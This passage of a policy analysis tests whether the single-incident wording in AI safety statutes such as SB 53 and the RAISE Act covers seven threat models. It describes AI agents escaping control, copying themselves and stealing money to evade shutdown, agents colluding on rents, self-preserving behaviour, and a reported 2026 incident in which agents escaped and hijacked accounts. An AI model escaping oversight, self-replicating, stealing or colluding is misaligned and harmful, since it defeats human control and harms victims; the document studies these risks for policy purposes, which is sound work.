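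Developers' own frameworks "served as a foundation" for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but the state legislatures added a single-incident requirement that the three main definitions lack. The difference in scale partly explains the addition. The cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2025 cost far more than the states' $1 billion property threshold, but only about a tenth of $200 billion, the least that OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" could mean. OpenAI can therefore exclude ordinary crime by size alone, while the states need some other filter.

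### Seven threat models against the definition

| Threat model | Result | Single-incident words | Conduct categories | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty weapon | one event is enough | no obstacle | met by expert-level help | one release can exceed 50 casualties |
| Attack on critical infrastructure | one event is enough | no obstacle | not met if people supervise the attack | deaths count, but lost income may not |
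| Coordinated cyber campaign | depends on the reading | decisive | not met if people supervise the attacks | some costs are uncertain |
| AI systems that copy themselves and earn money | depends on the reading | usually decisive | met by theft without supervision | stolen money counts, honest earnings don't |
| Many interacting agents | mostly outside | an obstacle to slow forms | usually not met | falls in share prices don't count |
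| Accumulative risk | outside until the last event | exclude the build-up | exclude most of the build-up | excludes much of the build-up |
| Gradual disempowerment | outside | not met | not met | not met |

The table assumes that a frontier model contributes materially to the harm.

Mass-casualty weapons are central by every measure, and they were also prominent in the California legislature. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (May 2025), from the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, listed chemical and biological weapons and "self-preserving behaviors" among the dangers researchers had found in advanced models. Chemical and biological weapons fit the definition easily, with staggered releases of small amounts as the main exception, but it is harder to tell whether self-preserving behaviors fit.

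An attack on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, can be one incident even if it affects a whole region. The property threshold is harder to meet. In August 2003, an accidental blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated the cost at about $6.4 billion, of which $4.2 billion was income lost by workers and investors and $380 million to $940 million was spoiled or wasted goods. If an AI system had caused the same blackout, the loss that most clearly counts as property would have been under $1 billion, so meeting the threshold would depend on whether a court also counted the $1 billion to $2 billion that the outage cost the utilities.

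The casualty threshold might settle the matter. G. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated in *Lights Out* (2012) that the blackout caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City. Few of those deaths would have an obvious individual link to the power cut, so a court would have to accept a statistical estimate as proof.

Whether the requirement covers coordinated cyber campaigns depends on how "single incident" is interpreted, as the example of the 300 firms shows. These campaigns are also a central threat model. OpenAI sets its "High" level for hacking partly because a model could scale up "the volume of existing cyberattacks", so the company treats more attacks of a familiar kind as a route to severe harm.

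### Systems that copy themselves and earn money

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes how AI agents might form a large population that nobody controls. In this scenario, someone steals a model's weights, its developer publishes them, or the model escapes. Copies then obtain computers, earn money by fraud or ordinary work, and use it to run more copies. They spread across many small, hidden groups of machines, so shutting down one group leaves the rest running. METR found no decisive barrier to this process once models are capable enough.

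In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents carried out only a small part of that sequence, escaping onto the internet and using other people's accounts. But companies take the threat seriously enough to plan for it. Google DeepMind has a tracked level for models stealthy enough that it can't rule out their "significantly undermining human control". The top tier of OpenAI's SB 53 document mentions models that "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". Loss of control also has its own chapter in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so this threat model passes the test of centrality as well.

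Unsupervised theft by AI agents is the clearest case in which the single-incident wording itself excludes a threat. Such theft satisfies the conduct requirement, and stolen money is property. But on the narrow reading, each theft is a separate incident unless a court treats the agents' escape from control as the incident. A court could do that only if the agents had escaped. If a developer published the model's weights and someone ran a copy with no instructions to stop, the copy may not have evaded anyone's control.

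Even under the broad reading, the requirement may be met too late. Suppose the copies rent 10,000 specialised chips at $2 an hour each and steal just enough to pay for them. They would steal about $175 million a year and pass $1 billion only in the sixth year. By then, a population that was easy to shut down at the start might be impossible to remove. METR's main concern is that the copies become hard to stop, which a threshold based on the amount stolen doesn't measure.

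The copies might also stop having a common controller. If they split into 100 groups that no longer communicate, each group would steal about $1.75 million a year. Legally, they would then resemble unconnected criminals who happen to use the same model, although they all came from one escape. The state could point to that shared origin, but it would not satisfy the broad reading, which requires a plan or a controller.

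### Harm from many interacting agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may get in one another's way (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fight (conflict), and agents may cooperate against the interests of everyone else (collusion). The danger can come from the interaction even when each agent works as its owner intended.

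A sudden failure of this kind can be a single incident. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index of US shares down about 9 percent, and most of the loss reversed within about half an hour. If frontier models caused a similar crash, it would meet the single-incident requirement, but trading isn't a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes, and the acts exclude falls in the value of shares.

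Collusion can cause harm more slowly. Suppose rental companies each let an AI agent set rents, and the agents learn to keep rents high by matching one another's prices. If 5 million households each paid $20 a month too much, they would lose $1.2 billion in a year. Price fixing can be a crime, but the acts list only murder, assault, extortion and theft. A court would have to find that the overcharge was theft or extortion before it considered how many incidents there were.

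Another obstacle arises when the agents come from several companies. Each developer assesses its own models, and each developer's models may contribute too little to the crash or the high rents for the contribution to be material. The Hugging Face attack did not raise this problem because all the agents belonged to OpenAI, and it did not raise the conduct problem because breaking into computers is a cyberattack. The definition covers multi-agent harm that resembles that attack, but most of the examples in Hammond and colleagues' field do not resemble it.

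Harm from interacting agents is a less central threat model than weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and none of the three severity definitions specifically mentions it. It does have a substantial research literature, and Google DeepMind expects the acceleration of AI research to come from "systems of models" working together rather than from one model.

### Accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that researchers have concentrated on "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system. She proposes a second, "accumulative" kind, in which manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, economic instability and lost trust each do limited damage but make one another harder to fix. Society becomes less resilient until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse.

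That last event might satisfy the statutory definition. Suppose years of small intrusions and false reports leave a region with weak utilities and a public that ignores official warnings. An AI system then attacks the grid without supervision, and 200 people die. The attack is one incident, even though earlier events made the region fragile. But if the trigger is a storm, then during the incident that kills people no model is engaging in the conduct the statute lists, and AI's earlier contributions don't bring that incident within the definition.

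The statute therefore never covers the build-up, and it covers the last step only in some versions of the scenario. The single-incident requirement is one reason the build-up is left out. Removing it would still leave much of the build-up uncovered, because misleading content, surveillance and economic disruption aren't listed conduct and often don't damage property.

A defender could reply that privacy, consumer and competition law already deal with the separate harms. Kasirzadeh argues that the harms interact, so handling each one adequately by itself may not be enough. That claim is hard to test before a collapse, and if a law required companies to forecast such interactions, they would have no established method for doing so. Anthropic's phrase about destabilized global systems could include accumulative risk, but the company's thresholds concern weapons, sabotage and automated research.

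### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes the threat model furthest from the statute. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who cooperate. If AI systems come to do most of that work, each institution will have less reason to respond to what people want.

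The changes would reinforce one another. Companies that earned most of their money without workers could press governments for favorable rules, and governments that depended on those companies for revenue would have less reason to refuse. People could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system sought power and no one chose the result. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would make it hard for a company or country to stop, because others would overtake it.

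One reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment would happen is that people would still have votes and property when it began, and AI advisers that served them well could warn them and help them organise. A country could also pay its citizens an income from the profits of automation. The dispute is largely about whether people would use those powers while they still could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers jobs and human autonomy, which are only part of this argument, so gradual disempowerment is discussed mainly in the research literature.

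Harm that results from millions of independent decisions fails the single-incident requirement on both the broad and narrow readings, because the decisions have no common plan or controller. It fails the conduct requirement because most of the decisions are lawful and people approve them. It also falls outside the measure of harm, because losing a job or political influence is neither a death nor damage to property. A statute would have to change all three provisions to cover it.

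### Which change would bring in which threat

If a legislature restored the words "scheme, or course of conduct" and changed nothing else, the statute would cover unsupervised cyber campaigns and replicating agents that remain under one controller, provided the losses were large enough. Both threat models recur in all three places, so on the narrow reading the single-incident wording excludes something central.

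If the legislature removed the oversight condition from the cyber category, the statute would cover infrastructure attacks that criminals closely direct, but its coverage of campaigns would still depend on how "single incident" is interpreted. If it counted lost income as well as property damage, losses from a blackout like the one in 2003 would clearly exceed $1 billion. Covering rents kept high by colluding AI agents would require changes to both the conduct categories and the single-incident requirement.

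None of these changes would extend the requirement to harmful manipulation that falls short of a listed crime. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section assessing that danger for the company's newest model, and OpenAI includes it in a document written partly for SB 53. The omission comes from the conduct categories, so it is not evidence against the single-incident test.

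### Would one large scenario bring the rest in anyway?

The best defence of the statutes is that they govern risk before any harm occurs. A model that can run a dangerous campaign can usually also cause one large incident, so its developer must assess the underlying capability even if a court would not count a campaign as a single incident. If this is true of nearly all such models, the single-incident requirement affects incident reports but excludes few dangerous models.

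The argument is strong for weapons, because a developer that prevented the expert-level help would prevent one large release and five small ones alike.

It is also strong for major cyberattacks. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program into companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. An AI system that could compromise one such supplier could plausibly exceed the property threshold in one incident. OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, seems capable of attacks at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. A developer with such a model could not credibly leave hacking out of its assessment on the grounds that each victim in a campaign would lose only $4 million.

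The overlap is weaker below that level. A model can meet OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking by removing bottlenecks that limit the number of attacks, while "Critical" requires abilities such as building exploits for many hardened systems. The criminal who got into more than 600 firewalls in early 2026 apparently did not need exploits of that kind. A model at the "High" level might attack hundreds of poorly protected firms and rarely succeed against a major supplier. A developer that studied only supplier attacks could conclude, perhaps correctly, that such a model poses no material risk of a $1 billion incident.

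A supplier attack and a distributed campaign would call for different safeguards. To prevent a supplier attack, a developer might block requests for help with unknown software flaws and check the identity of users who ask for advanced tools. Those measures would do little against an agent trying common passwords on thousands of firewalls. Stopping that agent depends more on spotting repeated, ordinary-looking activity across accounts.

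The defence of the single-incident requirement is most likely to fail for cheap, high-volume crime. To persuade 25,000 people to send $45,000 each, a model must sustain long, fluent conversations, but that ability would not enable it to take $1 billion from one victim. One of the largest known email frauds took more than $120 million from Google and Facebook, about 12 percent of the $1 billion threshold, through a series of payments.

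A single theft can exceed the threshold. The FBI attributed the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 to North Korea. But the thieves needed to compromise software that the exchange relied on, which is closer to the hacking that developers already assess. A defender might still argue that a persuasive model could trick one bank employee into opening the way to a huge theft. That risk is foreseeable, but whether it is "material" depends on how many further controls the thief would have to get past, and a developer can reasonably conclude that the model wouldn't get past them.

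Some harm needs many agents, and a test of one agent may not reveal what a thousand can do. Testing one agent alone would have been a poor guide to what hundreds did together at Hugging Face.

Since that attack, a developer can hardly say that coordination among agents is unforeseeable, and it could test groups of agents as well as single ones. But the overlap argument covers multi-agent harm only when the agents could also commit a large listed crime, such as breaking into one large supplier. It doesn't cover groups whose only harm is price collusion or a market crash, because that conduct isn't listed, whatever its scale.

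Where the overlap holds, it guarantees little more than an assessment. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that considers SB 53 too weak to be a federal standard, objects that the law includes no duty to reduce a known risk, no outside verification, no minimum standards and no emergency powers. The group doesn't mention the single-incident requirement, and its objections apply as much to a single disaster as to a campaign.

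A developer can satisfy the assessment duty by analysing a single large attack and writing nothing about campaigns of many small ones. OpenAI's SB 53 document, by contrast, includes campaigns among the examples at all three levels of its cyber scale. Another company could leave them out without breaking any of the three laws, as long as it described its risks honestly and followed its own framework.
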